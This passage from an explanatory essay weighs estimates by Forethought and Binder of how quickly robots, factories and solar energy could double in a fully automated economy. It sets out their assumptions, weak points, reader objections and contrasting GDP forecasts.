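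Forethought estimates the initial speed of the second stage in two ways. The first starts with American manufacturers, which produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of physical capital they held. At that rate, the capital could in principle reproduce itself in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories quickly would raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour would lower it to about a year.

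Forethought's estimates agree with Binder's, but they are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting its first method, and both groups assume that robots can do everything a worker does. The agreement is therefore better evidence for the arithmetic than for that assumption.

The two use different evidence for later speeds. Forethought guesses that each time the stock of robots doubles between one and five times, the cost of making a robot will halve, which would double the stock's growth rate. If each halving takes three doublings, the stock would have to grow about 12,000-fold before its doubling time fell from a year to 16 days, which would take just under six years. But this calculation extends an experience curve across more than 13 doublings of a product that barely exists, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the answer.

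Forethought also points out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and suggests days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots. Epoch AI accepts that animals prove physical things can double quickly, but considers them weak evidence about machines. Flies can reproduce without smelting aluminium or carrying power across 1,000 kilometres. Binder's list of parts is more informative because a critic can dispute any item on it.

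A reader of Forethought's newsletter compared Binder's work with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, which would take much longer but supply far more energy. Another reader, an engineer, calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for a machine shop that makes everything at a fifth of normal size, because most industrial processes run faster when they are smaller. Binder accepts that very small machines could double within days if they used power where they collected it. He doesn't think they could avoid the cost of wires and batteries if they had to store power overnight and send it across a country.

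### Testing the design

Nobody has built Binder's system, and some of its parts haven't lasted nearly as long as he needs. Researchers have run the catalyst in his batteries for only hundreds of the 8,760 hours in a year. He calculates that a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%, so this weakness seems minor. The perovskite film is a bigger risk. The best cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale. A sheet of plastic weighing 100 grams per square metre would also have to survive a year of wind, hail and rain.

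Panels that lasted only three months would do little harm to growth, because the system would double five or six times before they failed, and the failed panels would be a small fraction of the total. Their short life would do more harm once growth stopped, because rebuilding the system every three months would take about 12% of its output. Panels that failed within days would make the design unworkable.

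Binder used AI models to help design the system and to estimate the weight of the lightest workable factory for each process. Errors in these estimates would be easy to miss, so he compared ten of the most important ones with real American industries. Relative to the energy that passes through them, most of the real factories take one to six times as much energy to build as his. Real delivery vehicles take 19 times as much, partly because his never stop working. When he replaced all these estimates with the capital that American industry uses, the doubling time rose from 13 days to 32, not counting construction delays. His conclusion that energy could double within weeks therefore doesn't depend much on the AI's estimates, though the specific figure of 16 days does.

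The design also assumes sunny land and nights of ordinary length. Twelve hours of storage won't power a city through a week of cloud, and it won't help much in a northern winter, when the days are short and the sun is weak for months. A country in northern Europe would need longer power lines, much more storage or another source of energy. An economy built for growth could put its factories in deserts, but not everyone who needs winter heating could move there.

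Other industries might not keep up with energy. In a version of the whole-economy model with more efficient production methods, Binder set the cost of energy to zero and found that the growth rate rose only from 1.15 a year to about 1.5. The economy would still take five to six months to double, because machine tools and steel would limit growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to become much faster too. He is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips, which need long supply chains and advanced factories, and he hasn't designed faster ways to make them.

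One reader thought the most advanced chips would be the main obstacle. The reader argued that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that extra spending might not speed up construction enough, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for slow construction by starting more factories. But he admitted that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger category in his tables. He also assumes that AI workers need roughly as much computing as a human brain. If they needed a thousand times more, he accepts that growth could be much slower for a while.

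Because Binder leaves out these industries, and anything omitted can only slow the system down, 16 days is the fastest this particular design could be. A better design might be faster. The figure also isn't a minimum speed that AI engineers could certainly achieve, which Epoch AI's argument from human-level experts would require. To establish that minimum, someone would have to show that the robots, vehicles and chips could multiply just as fast.

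### How likely is any of it?

Binder discussed the series with Moorhouse (2026) in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo, who reposted the episode on a forum, commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had given very little evidence of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, because none of the calculations gives a probability that AI will learn to do all physical work, that companies will develop the thin panels, or that governments will let robots cover a desert with them.

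Binder argues that the usual obstacles would only delay growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, he reasons, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. For a similar case, the weak-links model gave a gain of only 3.6 times with Jones and Tonetti's preferred setting, because that calculation kept every worker in the same job. Binder is right that people would move, though an accountant might need years to become a good electrician.

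He also thinks that a country that banned the robots would soon fall behind one that allowed them, so some country would eventually allow them. That makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but a 20-year delay would still matter to a forecast for 2060. Countries have also kept some profitable technologies under tight control for decades, including nuclear weapons material.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider GDP growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5% more reasonable, although they expect AI's abilities to keep rising quickly. This doesn't directly contradict Binder, because GDP measures the value of goods and services, while he calculates physical output after full automation and doesn't say when that will come. If robots made steel almost free, steel production could multiply while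 adding little to GDP. Moll and Imas also decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so someone could accept their forecast for the 2030s and still take Binder's calculations seriously for 2060.

Demand is a more serious obstacle to treating the 16-day doubling time as a forecast. One reader asked who would buy all the output of an economy that doubled every month. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that started at today's size and doubled every 16 days would be ten times as large in under eight weeks. It might keep growing if countries were in an arms race or if people thought of enormous new projects. Otherwise the owners of the robots would have little reason to continue at that speed, and energy use in 2060 would depend on what people wanted the energy for.
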